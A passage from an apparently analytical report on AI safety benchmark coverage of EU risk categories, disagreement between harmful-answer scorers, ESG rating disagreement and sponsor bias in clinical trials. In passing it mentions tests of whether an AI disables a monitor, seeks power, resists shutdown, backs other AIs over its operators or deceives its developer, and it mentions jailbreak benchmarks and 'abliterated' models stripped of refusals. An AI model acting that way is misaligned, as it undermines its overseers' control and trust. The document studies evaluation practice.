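| AI research and development | 0 | 0% |

A question can belong to several categories, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Bias ranks second by number of questions but ranks below reliability when each benchmark counts equally, because one large benchmark, BBQ, supplies 96% of the bias questions.

The zeros are the most striking result, since all three of those capabilities are central to loss of control. The high counts are harder to interpret. MMLU, a large collection of academic and professional exam questions, accounts for most of the hallucination total because the labelling treats a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. An exam question about history therefore counts as a safety test, although a model that gets it wrong may not know the answer.

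The team had to decide which of these narrow categories contribute to each of the Code's four named risks. It counted hallucination and bias as contributing to harmful manipulation, which gave that risk 88.2% coverage. Cyber offence got 0.8%, CBRN 1.7% and loss of control 0.4%. Without hallucination and bias, manipulation would look neglected too, because the 642 questions directly about manipulation, persuasion or deception are about 0.3% of the total.

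*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, reaches almost the opposite assessment of the same risks, describing cybersecurity testing as "quite mature" and the evaluation of harmful manipulation as "in its early stages". Vanschoren examined specialised safety benchmarks, including Meta's CyberSecEval, which covers offensive hacking and several other cyber risks. Both assessments can be accurate because they cover different tests.

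The team chose the six benchmarks because they are a reasonable sample of what developers cite in public, but they represent AI risk evaluation as a whole poorly. MMLU and BBQ supply 89% of the questions, and neither was designed to test for hacking or loss of control. Fixed questions with fixed answers also can't show whether an AI agent would disable a monitor, because that requires an environment with a monitor in it. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations whose subjects include power-seeking, and METR and Apollo Research were already testing models for autonomy and scheming. The zeros therefore apply only to six public benchmarks in 2025. They don't show that nobody was testing for loss of control then, and they are even less informative about the field now.

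### Old tests under new headings

In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) linked specialised safety benchmarks to particular harms, and each harm to one of the Code's four risks. They kept the benchmarks that they thought gave the clearest evidence and used them to build the Systemic Risk Index, a public dashboard that grades 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks.

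The pipeline keeps each benchmark's scoring criterion but changes the items. It rewords a request, switches between formal and casual language, turns an instruction into a question, or asks the model to reconsider its answer. It also places the request in an invented workplace with documents and earlier messages. Answers to the original versions do not count towards the grade, because models may have seen the public questions during training. Using each item's worst result across the altered versions, instead of its average, lowers models' scores by 14 to 37 points.

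Rewriting can also change what a test measures. A human rater compared 96 altered items with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm. The figure was 67% for manipulation items, and 50% for manipulation items that the pipeline had only reworded or put in a different register. Each of those two groups had only eight items, so the 50% figure is rough, but it fits the view in the paper that manipulation is hard to rewrite without changing the test.

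Much of what the pipeline leaves out concerns dangerous ability. It gives models a set of cybercrime jobs without any tools, so the test shows whether a model agrees to help but not whether it could finish. A multiple-choice test of weapons knowledge appears on the dashboard for information only. Users can bring ability back in with a slider, which combines a model's safety score *s* with a measure of its general capability *c*:

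score = *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

A model with a safety score of 80 and a capability of 60 scores 80 when the weight *w* is 0, about 57 when it is 0.5, and 40 when it is 1. But *c* comes from a general intelligence index, so the adjustment is the same whether a model ranks where it does because of its skill in mathematics or in virology. Google's and Anthropic's thresholds concern specific dangerous abilities, so this score can't be used to tell whether a model has crossed one.

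Coverage is also very uneven. Including the tests that don't count, the dashboard has eleven for harmful manipulation, five for cyber offence, three for CBRN and one for loss of control. The loss-of-control test gives the model fixed answers to choose from, and the choices indicate whether it favours gaining power or staying in operation, and whether it would back other AIs over its human operators. The overall grades match a simple average of the four risks, so this single test determines a quarter of the result. It adds to a category that the six general benchmarks barely covered, but it measures a model's preferences rather than its ability to evade an overseer.

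A category with eleven tests can still be poorly covered. Several of the eleven manipulation tests are about political leanings. One compares how a model rates democratic and autocratic leaders, and another checks whether it agrees with statements from a mid-century scale of authoritarian personality. None of the eleven measures a change in a real person's beliefs or behaviour, which is the harm in the Code's definition. Unlike most leaderboards, the dashboard lets users see which tests lie behind a grade, but when 21 people tried it, only ten agreed that they understood what the score does not represent.

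### How the list creates the gap

A gap is a risk category with few or no tests, so researchers can find gaps only in the categories their taxonomy lists. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) put the number of AI risk taxonomies at 74 or more and add a new version of their own.

Suppose an evaluator sorts seven tests twice, once by the social impacts that Reuel and colleagues used and once by the four risks named in the EU Code.

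| Test | Seven social impacts | Four named EU risks |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes in the model's answers | Bias | None |
| Requests for mass propaganda | Sensitive content | Harmful manipulation |
| Accuracy across dialects | Unequal performance | None |
| Energy used per answer | Environmental costs | None |
| Extraction of personal data | Privacy | None |
| Cost of running the model | Financial costs | None |
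| Moderators' pay and conditions | Labour | None |

The evaluator has covered all seven items on the social-impact list and one of the four risks on the EU list. Adding a hacking test would raise its EU coverage to two of four but would not change its social-impact coverage.

The number of categories also affects measured coverage. Splitting loss of control into evading oversight, self-replication and AI research would expand the EU list from four headings to six, so the same seven tests would cover one heading in six instead of one in four. Rules for mapping tests to categories can have the opposite effect. If bias counts towards manipulation, as it did in the count of 194,955 questions, the stereotype test becomes a second test of manipulation.

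All three counts miss much of the testing that developers and governments arrange with specialist evaluators. Reuel and colleagues looked at reports from METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AISI but excluded them because they dealt with other subjects, such as biosecurity. The team that sorted the 194,955 questions knew about specialised testing by METR and Apollo Research but left it out because it was often confidential and not part of the public, standardised evidence. The team then found gaps in areas where those groups work. Emmerson and colleagues used only public benchmarks. Future counts could miss even more, since the EU tender's new tools will be private.

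People also disagree about what should be on the EU's list. In March 2025, lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to the Commission to object that the draft Code made assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary (*Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, 2025). They said this was never the intention of the agreement. If those risks had been on the compulsory list, anyone counting evaluations against it would have had to look for different tests. One candidate is *EU-Agent-Bench*, which checks whether AI agents break EU rules on matters such as data protection, discrimination and scientific integrity when a user makes a harmless request. None of these subjects is listed separately among the four named risks.

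COMPL-AI offers another interpretation of the AI Act, translating it into technical requirements and testing models against them with 27 benchmarks. INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia, launched it with ETH Zurich and the company LatticeFlow AI. A researcher measuring how well existing tests cover the Act could start from the Code's named risks or from COMPL-AI's requirements, and would probably get different answers.

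A risk list based on experience has its own bias. Galdon Clavell and colleagues drew theirs from audits of more than fifty AI systems, and they say it is most developed in the areas that their clients' systems made them work on. They call the structure "a residue of practice, not a neutral partition of the risk space". They usefully record ways a risk can arise even before they have a test for them. For example, their method has an entry, but no test yet, for personal data leaking from one customer of a shared AI system to another. This reveals a missing test only if somebody has already thought of the problem. An earlier version of the taxonomy had no category for AI agents, so a count based on it could not have shown that tests of agents were missing.

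Some gaps may still be real. A sensible check is to sort the same tests under several independent lists of risks and see which gaps remain. Loss of control appears to have little coverage in both the six general benchmarks and the specialised ones that Emmerson and colleagues selected, so the shortage of public benchmarks for it is probably real. The evidence would be stronger if the two teams hadn't both started from the EU's categories.

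### From counts to funding

Counts can show where published effort lies if the unit is sensible. A persuasion study with 1,000 human participants counts as one evaluation, while a set of exam questions written in an afternoon might count as hundreds. Counting also treats all tests in a category as equivalent. Researchers can check whether they are by running several of them on the same models.

Linking that effort to funding is much harder. The dataset that Reuel and colleagues released includes each model's developer, its region, the year, and whether the evaluator was the developer or an outsider, but not who paid the outsider. The other two counts don't trace funding either, so none of the three can separate a funder's influence from causes such as ease of measurement or worries about reputation.

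Most of the six general benchmarks are older than the AI Act, so the EU's list can't have caused their concentration on hallucination and bias. The Systemic Risk Index matches the EU's list exactly only because Emmerson and colleagues sorted existing benchmarks under the Code's headings.

A better study would record who paid for each evaluation and when it began. It would then compare the number of new tests before and after a call for proposals, both in the categories the call named and in those it left out. The researchers would need to fix their list of categories in advance, preferably using one the funder had not written. They could begin with the 248 later sources that Reuel and colleagues collected and check the acknowledgements for funders. The EU tender will provide another natural test as its contractors publish results, but a rise in cyber evaluations after 2026 would be hard to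 interpret because models have become much better at hacking, which would give evaluators good reason to build more of those tests regardless of who was funding them.

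## How far shared categories lead to the same measurement

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines whether tests in the same category are equivalent, using five popular benchmarks for harmful answers: HarmEval, HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and ForbiddenQuestions. All five take their harm categories from major AI providers' usage policies, which set out what customers may not do with a model. If shared categories were enough to produce the same measurement, the five benchmarks should give similar results.

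### Five scorers for the same answers

A benchmark of this kind has a prompt set, which is a collection of harmful requests, and a scorer, which turns a model's answer into a verdict. The scorer consists of a judge (another AI model), the judge's instructions and examples, and a scale or cut-off. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ran each benchmark's prompt set with every scorer, which gave 25 combinations. They tested 13 open models: four widely used general ones, three "abliterated" versions modified to remove the tendency to refuse, and six popular fine-tunes, some specialised in finance or medicine.

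Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers graded that same answer, so any difference between their scores on a given prompt set comes from the scoring. The ForbiddenQuestions results show how large that difference can be.

| Scorer | What it takes for an answer to count as unsafe | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Some level of answer | 0.97 |
| StrongREJECT | No refusal, plus specific and convincing content | about 0.45 |
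| HarmEval | An ethical concern | about 0.35 |
| HEx-PHI | A high degree of compliance that violates policy | about 0.29 |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | about 0.12 |

Suppose a developer will release a model only if its unsafe rate is below 0.20. A model with these average results would pass under the JailbreakBench scorer and fail under the other four.

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer also gave failure rates near the maximum on the other prompt sets, so the ForbiddenQuestions prompts are not the cause. Because it fails nearly every answer, it can't distinguish cautious models from reckless ones, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out of the comparisons that depend on that distinction.

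Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested whether a benchmark's scorer or its prompt set matters more by holding one fixed and swapping the other. The median standard deviation in the unsafe rate was 15.5 percentage points when they swapped scorers and 9.9 when they swapped prompt sets. They call the comparison suggestive, and scorers caused more variation than prompts for only 8 of the 13 models (p = 0.05, one-sided test). Even the smaller variation is enough to move a model across many plausible thresholds.

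Some of the variation comes from how the benchmarks were built. HarmEval used an automatic filter to select prompts with highly toxic wording, and the scorers disagreed most about the answers to those prompts (an average standard deviation of 0.197). They disagreed least on the prompts from StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench (0.107 and 0.108), which looked for requests with specific answers or for behaviour that a model could carry out in text. Among the scorers, JailbreakBench's strict rule gave the steadiest results across prompt sets (0.056). This may be partly because low unsafe rates leave less room for variation, but that can't be the whole reason. StrongREJECT has a similarly low rate on its own prompts (0.211 against 0.201) and was the least steady of the four usable scorers (0.142).

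A strict scorer and a lenient one could still put models in the same order, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell also compared ranks, with 1 for the least safe model and 13 for the safest. Ranks at the extremes hardly changed. Google's Gemma 2 stayed between 11 and 13 under every combination, and two of the abliterated models stayed between 1 and 4. Ranks in the middle changed much more. WiroAI-Finance, a finance model, moved across nine positions, while a medical model and another finance model each moved across six. Buyers choosing between two middling models are the most likely to need a benchmark, but they could get a different answer depending on which one they use.

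### Whether two benchmarks agree on a category

Overall scores can hide disagreement about particular harms. Khan and Hadfield-Menell looked for such disagreement using the multitrait-multimethod comparison, which the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published in 1959. For example, if two questionnaires both measure anxiety, their anxiety scores should agree more closely than one questionnaire's scores for anxiety and sociability. If they don't, the scores may depend more on the questionnaire than on the trait.

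Here the harm categories are the traits and the benchmarks are the methods. For each category, Khan and Hadfield-Menell calculated two averages:

- The *convergent* correlation compares different benchmarks on the same category. It is high if, say, two benchmarks' privacy questions put the 13 models in a similar order.
- The *discriminant* correlation compares different categories within the same benchmark, such as privacy and fraud in HEx-PHI.

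Both correlations are Spearman rank correlations, which are 1 when two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. A category passes if its convergent correlation is higher than its other correlation.

| Category | Convergent | Discriminant | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 | Yes |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 | Yes |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 | Yes |
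| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 | Yes |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 | No |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 | No |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 | No |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 | No |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 | No |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 | No |

A model's rank on privacy in one benchmark is a poor predictor of its rank on privacy in another, and a better predictor of its rank on unrelated harms in the same benchmark. Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the prompts on which scorers disagreed most and found many borderline cases. Some ask how surveillance cameras or data breaches can expose private information. Some scorers penalise any substantial explanation, while others penalise only answers with steps that a reader could follow. Other prompts concern race or politics. Models often refuse these but explain the subject anyway, and a scorer with a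 broad test of ethical concern may still mark the answer as unsafe.

The passes are much weaker evidence than they look. Fraud passes by 0.029 and malware fails by 0.027, but 13 models are far too few to distinguish those results. A single correlation of 0.84 across 13 models has a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 0.5 to 0.95, and averaging several correlations doesn't narrow it nearly enough to make a gap of 0.03 meaningful. A better reading is that different benchmarks rank models similarly on fairly concrete harms, and that the order is much the same whichever concrete harm they test. A model that seldom refuses will help with both fraud and malware. The three abliterated models probably strengthen this pattern, because they tend to rank among the least safe for every harm.

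In Wallach and colleagues' scheme, these benchmarks share a background concept of privacy, but each has its own systematised version. Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched categories by their labels, and acknowledge that two prompt sets with the same label may not test the same thing. This weakens the result as a test of any one benchmark, but matching by label is relevant to a funder's list, which often supplies only labels.

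### What a crossed comparison can't settle

The models are small (the four general ones have seven to nine billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training), and the leading commercial models are very different systems. Scorers might agree more about the commercial models if those models refuse clearly, or less if their refusals are long and partly helpful. Khan and Hadfield-Menell worry about the second possibility, because a judge that worked well on older answers may misread hedged ones. They treat each scorer as a whole, so their design can't separate the effect of the judge from that of its instructions or cut-off. Most of the harms are ones a customer might ask about in a chat, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell suggest extending the method to cyber and biological risks.

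The most important gap for the study of funders is the lack of a comparison group, since all five benchmarks draw on providers' policies. To find out whether a common source makes benchmarks more alike, a researcher would need to run a second group, built from a different list, on the same models. Those benchmarks might agree about fraud just as well, which would mean the shared source contributed nothing to that agreement. Or they might agree about privacy even less, which would mean the shared source accounted for some of the low figure of 0.290. The present results show that shared categories are not enough to produce agreement, but they don't show how much sharing them helps.

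These benchmarks also illustrate how categories can spread without payment. Usage policies are public, so anyone who needs a list of harms can copy one. Khan and Hadfield-Menell chose the benchmarks for their common source and did not examine who had funded them. A researcher who attributes every match between a benchmark's headings and a developer's list to funding will therefore overestimate funding's effect. The developer may still have shaped the benchmark by publishing its list first.

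### From one kind of safety to another

Developers and regulators often want to know whether a model is safe in general, which requires results on one benchmark to carry over to others. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four benchmarks. The benchmarks cover social bias (BBQ), whether a model repeats common falsehoods (TruthfulQA), whether it refuses the right requests (XSTest and OR-Bench combined), and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Gringras registered the main hypotheses in advance and analysed 60,112 responses.

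The coefficient *G* measures how reliably an average over these benchmarks separates safer models from less safe ones, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Gringras estimates *G* at 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.879. A true value of 0.251 would make the average almost useless for ranking models, but the interval is too wide to show whether the average is reliable. Gringras draws the more modest conclusion that nobody should base a release decision on a single composite score.

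Individual results show how the average can mislead. In a smaller experiment with five of the models, GPT-5.2 had the worst score on multiple-choice questions about bias (90.0%) and the best on those about sycophancy (57.1%), so its overall rank would depend on how many questions of each kind the evaluator included.

Gringras also found that the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation in outcomes, while the choice of scaffold, the software around a model that divides up or reviews its work, explains 0.5%. Part of the benchmark effect must reflect difficulty, because models answering directly gave the safe answer to 91% of the bias questions but only 34% of the sycophancy questions. A harder benchmark can lower every model's score without changing how the models rank.

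The smaller experiment is more relevant to shared categories. Gringras asked the same models the same questions, once with answer options and once without, and combined the results for direct answers and answers assembled from several calls to the model.

| Benchmark | Safe answers with options | Safe answers without options |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% |
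| Bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |

The order also changed on sycophancy. GPT-5.2 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 57% to 42% when the questions came with answer options, and Opus led by 75% to 60% when they didn't. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge scored the open ones, so the difference between the two results combines the effects of format and scorer. A risk list normally specifies neither, so two evaluators could test "sycophancy" with the same questions and rank the models differently.

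Gringras's four benchmarks come from no common list, but they can't serve as the comparison group that Khan and Hadfield-Menell lack, because they are meant to measure different properties. A bias test and a sycophancy test may both be accurate even if their results show low agreement.

### Splitting a disagreement into its parts

Research on company ratings offers a way to separate the effect of a list of categories from the effect of how they are measured. Several agencies rate companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct for investors. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of 924 companies. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, whereas credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 0.99. Because investors rather than the rated companies pay for ESG ratings, the disagreement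 is unlikely to come from agencies trying to please the companies they rate.

Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and averaged each agency's indicators within a category. They then estimated how much weight each agency gives to each category. In a 2019 working paper of the same title, Berg, Koelbel and Rigobon set out the arithmetic. A company's rating *R* from one agency is approximately a weighted sum of its category scores *C*, with weights *w*:

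*R* = *w*₁*C*₁ + *w*₂*C*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*C*ₙ

This simple formula reproduces the ratings well, accounting for 79% to 99% of the variation in each agency's ratings in the 2022 study. It also allows an exact split of the difference between two fitted ratings, from raters A and B:

- *Scope* is the contribution of the categories that only A uses, minus the contribution of those that only B uses. One agency might count lobbying while another leaves it out.
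- *Measurement* is the difference between A's and B's scores in the categories they share, multiplied by a common set of weights *w*\*. Two agencies might both rate labour practices, one by staff turnover and the other by the number of court cases.
- *Weight* is whatever remains. It arises because the raters attach different importance to the same categories.

Suppose two evaluators, A and B, rate the safety of the same AI model out of 100. Both test cyber risk and manipulation, but only A tests privacy and only B tests bias.

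| Category | A's score | A's weight | B's score | B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 80 | 0.5 | 60 | 0.3 |
| Manipulation | 70 | 0.3 | 40 | 0.5 |
| Privacy | 50 | 0.2 | – | – |
| Bias | – | – | 90 | 0.2 |
| Overall rating | 71 | | 56 | |

A's rating is 15 points higher than B's. Privacy adds 10 points to A's total and bias adds 18 to B's, so scope contributes 10 − 18 = −8. Berg and colleagues get the common weights from a regression on both raters' data, but this example uses the average of the two evaluators' weights, which is 0.4 for each shared category. Measurement then contributes 0.4 × (80 − 60) + 0.4 × (70 − 40) = 20. The shared categories supply 61 points of A's total and 38 of B's, a difference of 23, so the remaining 3 points come from weight. Together, the three parts equal the gap in ratings, −8 + 20 + 3 = 15.

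If each evaluator dropped the category that only it tests and changed nothing else, the gap would grow from 15 points to 23, because the difference in scope had offset part of the difference in measurement. A common list can therefore make two evaluators disagree more, although in the ESG data, differences in scope usually added to the disagreement.

On average across all pairs of agencies, Berg and colleagues attribute 56% of the disagreement to measurement, 38% to scope and 6% to weight. The shares vary widely between pairs. Scope accounts for 81% of the disagreement between KLD and MSCI, two ratings from the same company that probably rest on similar data. Measurement accounts for 79% of the disagreement between Moody's and Refinitiv, which cover similar categories but score them differently. The 2019 version of the paper, which covered five agencies, put measurement at 53%, scope at 44%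 and weight at 3%.

The split also depends on how the researchers draw the categories. With a standard list of 26 broader ones, measurement's share rises to 60%. If Berg and colleagues had compared only identical indicators, they say, they would have found nothing in common between the agencies and attributed all the disagreement to scope. An alternative statistical method makes scope about as important as measurement. The 56% therefore can't be applied directly to AI evaluations. The agencies also never agreed to use the 64 categories, which the researchers imposed afterwards. The broader finding that raters can disagree a great deal even after someone has aligned their categories does carry over.

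The agencies' scores correlate at only 0.59 even on whether a company has separate people as chair and chief executive, which should be easy to establish. Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency that scores a company well in one category tends to score it well in others. This effect explains about 15% of the variation in category scores. One possible cause is that analysts specialise in particular companies, so a good general impression influences every score. Another is that some agencies mark a company down whenever it leaves a question unanswered.

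A similar effect may explain the high discriminant correlations in the five AI benchmarks. A judge that scores a certain style of answer too generously will raise the scores of the same models in every category. Researchers could check for this by having people grade a sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

### What the scoring rule decides

A list of categories most strongly affects what evaluators leave out. Usage policies concern what customers do, so all five benchmarks that Khan and Hadfield-Menell studied test how a model responds to harmful requests, and none tests whether a model would deceive its developer on its own initiative. Swapping scorers among the five benchmarks cannot reveal this omission, however much the scorers' results differ.

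A shared heading does much less to determine how a category is measured. Under the same heading, the same answers received unsafe rates of 0.12 and 0.97, and privacy rankings were nearly unrelated. Whoever writes the scoring rule chooses between those outcomes, and the choice can be as much about policy as technique. Berg and colleagues regard differences in scope and weight as legitimate, because investors care about different things, but consider differences in measurement a problem if ratings should rest on objective facts. That distinction is harder to maintain for AI. Who chairs a company's board is a matter of fact, but whether a general explanation of how data breaches expose people counts as harmful depends on how one values information against the risk of misuse. In these benchmarks, the answer is in a judge's instructions, where few people will look for it.

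When a funder helps write the scenarios and thresholds, as the AI Office does under the EU's tender, it also takes part in these choices. Results from different evaluators should then agree more closely, but some of that agreement will come from the evaluators following the same instructions.

Researchers on ESG ratings have argued for shared categories but not standardised scores. Berg and colleagues suggest that regulators could require agencies to map their data to one taxonomy, which would make comparison easier and still let each agency measure in its own way. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising the ratings themselves because that would "set in stone an imperfect measure", open to manipulation by companies, and discourage research into better ones. Shared categories without standardised scores could also suit AI evaluation, provided that evaluators publish enough for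 outsiders to see why their results differ. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ask for the judge's version, its instructions and examples, the scale, the threshold and the evidence that the judge is accurate. Earlier drafts of those instructions would probably show more of a funder's influence than the category headings do.

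## Sponsored clinical trials: what the sponsor's money changes

Medicine has much better evidence than AI on how a funder affects a test. Most reports of clinical trials say who paid, so researchers can sort trials by funder and compare the results. Hundreds of published studies have done this since the mid-1990s, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (Sismondo, 2021). Most of this research concerns bias in trial results, but some also covers how sponsors influence which questions researchers study.

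### Decisions before the first patient

A clinical trial usually assigns patients at random to two or more treatments and compares what happens to them. A company that pays for a trial can influence all the choices that must be made before anyone enrols: the question, the comparison treatment and its dose, the patients, the outcome and the length of follow-up.

| Choice | How it can favour the sponsor's drug | Similar choice in AI evaluation |
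|---|---|---|
| Question | Study weight gain when the drug is already known to cause little of it | Test a risk on which the model is already known to do well |
| Comparison | Give the rival drug at too low or too high a dose | Give the rival model fewer tools or less time |
| Patients | Enrol people whom the rival drug has already failed | Use prompts that the rival model is known to mishandle |
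| Outcome | Measure cholesterol instead of heart attacks | Count refusals instead of harm |
| Follow-up | Stop before a slow side effect appears | Study one conversation instead of months of use |

The examples about weight gain, dose and earlier treatment come from *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006), a study of trials that compared newer schizophrenia drugs.

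Cholesterol is a surrogate outcome, a convenient measurement that stands in for what patients care about, such as whether they have a heart attack. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* (Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues, 2007) examined 192 trials that compared statins, which lower cholesterol, with each other or with other drugs. All but three reported only surrogate outcomes. Only 95 of the 192 disclosed industry funding, so this looks more like a habit of the whole field than something companies imposed.

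### The Cochrane review

The main review of this research is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), published by Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. It includes 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funders. Together, these papers cover more than 8,000 trials.

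| Finding in industry-funded studies | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on benefits | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

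The risk ratio is the proportion of industry-funded studies with a given result divided by the proportion of other studies with that result. If 50 of every 100 independently funded studies favoured the drug, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 industry-funded studies did.

Lundh and colleagues rate the evidence on benefits as moderate in quality, the evidence on conclusions as low, and the evidence on harms as very low. The confidence interval for harms is wide enough to include a large effect in either direction. Unfortunately, the evidence on harms is also the most relevant to AI safety tests, because a trial's search for side effects is the part that most resembles them.

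Lundh and colleagues also compared industry-funded studies with the rest on standard measures of quality. They found no difference in whether patients were properly assigned at random, whether staff could predict the next patient's group, how many patients dropped out, or whether the report left out some outcomes. Industry-funded studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or staff from knowing who gets which treatment. Lundh and colleagues conclude that there is an industry bias that the standard checks can't explain.

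### How a well-run trial can still be tilted

The standard checks look for errors in how researchers carried out a trial. The National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023) defines bias similarly, as a systematic error in a study's results. A trial can be free of such errors and still answer a question that the sponsor chose because it expected a favorable answer.

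The dose of the comparison drug can vary with who sponsors the trial. By the mid-1990s, studies had found that risperidone, a drug for schizophrenia, worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day. Higher doses caused more movement problems, such as tremor and stiffness, with no extra benefit. Heres and colleagues found that risperidone's manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg in its own trials, while its competitors consistently used higher doses and some allowed up to 12 mg. Trials comparing olanzapine with other drugs often capped olanzapine at 15 mg a day, which ruled out its most effective dose of 20 mg.

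Suppose the two drugs are equally good when doctors use them well. The doses below are realistic, but the results are invented.

| Trial | Risperidone | Olanzapine | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at a good dose | 4 mg: symptoms fall 20 points, 10% have movement problems | 20 mg: symptoms fall 20 points, 10% have movement problems | Neither |
| Too little olanzapine | 4 mg: 20 points, 10% | 15 mg: 16 points, 10% | Risperidone |
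| Too much risperidone | 12 mg: 20 points, 30% | 20 mg: 20 points, 10% | Olanzapine |

Each sponsor could assign patients at random, keep everyone blind to the treatment and publish every result. Both trials would correctly report what happened at the doses they used. A doctor who read only one of them would still get the wrong idea about which drug to prescribe.

The choice of outcome can also decide which drug wins. Cochrane's *Olanzapine versus other atypical antipsychotics for schizophrenia* covers 50 studies and finds olanzapine somewhat more effective than risperidone and three other drugs, but worse for weight gain. A trial that measured symptoms would therefore favour olanzapine, while one that measured weight would favour its competitors, even if no one distorted the results.

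### Contradictory winners

Heres and colleagues examined how often trials that compared newer antipsychotics directly favoured the sponsor's drug. Of the 42 trial reports they collected, 33 had company funding, and 30 of those had usable abstracts. They removed the drugs' names and doses from these abstracts and gave them to two doctors who didn't know who had paid for the trials. The doctors always agreed on the direction of the result, which favoured the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30 abstracts (90%). Among the peer-reviewed reports, the figure was 19 of 21.

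Trials comparing olanzapine and risperidone reached opposite conclusions depending on which company had paid. The idea that companies only test good drugs doesn't easily explain this, since the two drugs can't both be better than each other overall. But the doctors rated abstracts, so the 90% reflects both how the trials were designed and how their reports presented the results. Some reports described the advantages of the sponsor's drug in detail and gave unfavourable findings one sentence at the end.

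Two of the researchers read the full reports to look for causes. They knew who the sponsors were, which may have made them more likely to see bias. They found possible problems in doses, patient selection, statistics and wording, but emphasised that most were subtle and that nothing proved these problems had changed the results. They also praised the companies' trials for careful data collection and central randomisation. The nine trials without company funding were often too small to detect a difference between drugs.

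The choice of doses can also skew a drug comparison when the funder has nothing to sell. The US government paid for CATIE, a large comparison of antipsychotics in which olanzapine did relatively well. MDedge's *CATIE's surprises* reports that some critics attributed this to olanzapine's higher dosing. Patients on ziprasidone took an average of about 113 mg a day, 30% below the amount generally considered equivalent to the olanzapine dose.

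### Companies rarely test against each other

Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues (2015) looked beyond psychiatry in *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored*. They took a random half of the trials published in 2011 and kept the 319 that compared active treatments directly and had at least 100 patients. Companies funded 182 of these, which enrolled 82% of all the patients. The results favoured the experimental treatment in 83% of the company-funded trials and 59% of those with only nonprofit funding. Both figures are high estimates, because a trial counted as favourable if even one of its main outcomes came out well.

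Part of the difference comes from the type of trial. A superiority trial tests whether a new treatment is better than an existing one. A noninferiority trial tests whether it is worse by more than a fixed margin, and an equivalence trial tests whether it differs by more than a fixed margin in either direction. Companies used noninferiority and equivalence trials more often than other funders did, and 55 of their 57 such trials succeeded. When Flacco and colleagues adjusted for design and size, the odds of a favourable result were still 2.8 times as high with company funding.

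The margin strongly affects what counts as success. Heres and colleagues criticised trials that set it at just over 60% of the older drug's effect. If the older drug lowers a symptom score by 20 points, the new one passes if the trial rules out an effect smaller than about 12 points. Most patients would probably not call those two drugs equivalent.

Rival companies could, in principle, pay for a trial together and agree on fair doses. Flacco and colleagues found only 23 trials with more than one company sponsor, and only three of those had two companies paying to compare their own drugs against each other. In most of the others, the sponsors jointly owned a drug in the trial, or one sponsor owned both drugs being compared.

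*Industry sponsorship and selection of comparators in randomized clinical trials* (Lathyris et al., 2010) found a similar pattern in 577 trials that 15 large companies registered in 2006. In 67% of them, all the treatments compared belonged to one company. Such a trial might compare a drug with a placebo, or two doses of the same drug. It can show that the drug works, but not whether a patient should take it instead of a competitor's. Together, the companies can therefore produce plenty of sound evidence that leaves out the comparison doctors most need.

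### Promising drugs and other explanations

Companies can reasonably reply that they run many small early studies before they pay for a large trial, and drop the drugs that do badly. The remaining drugs should therefore succeed more often than a random selection would. Flacco and colleagues list this as one of four explanations, along with more rigorous trials, designs that favour the sponsor, and failure to publish bad results. They say nobody can yet tell how much each contributes.

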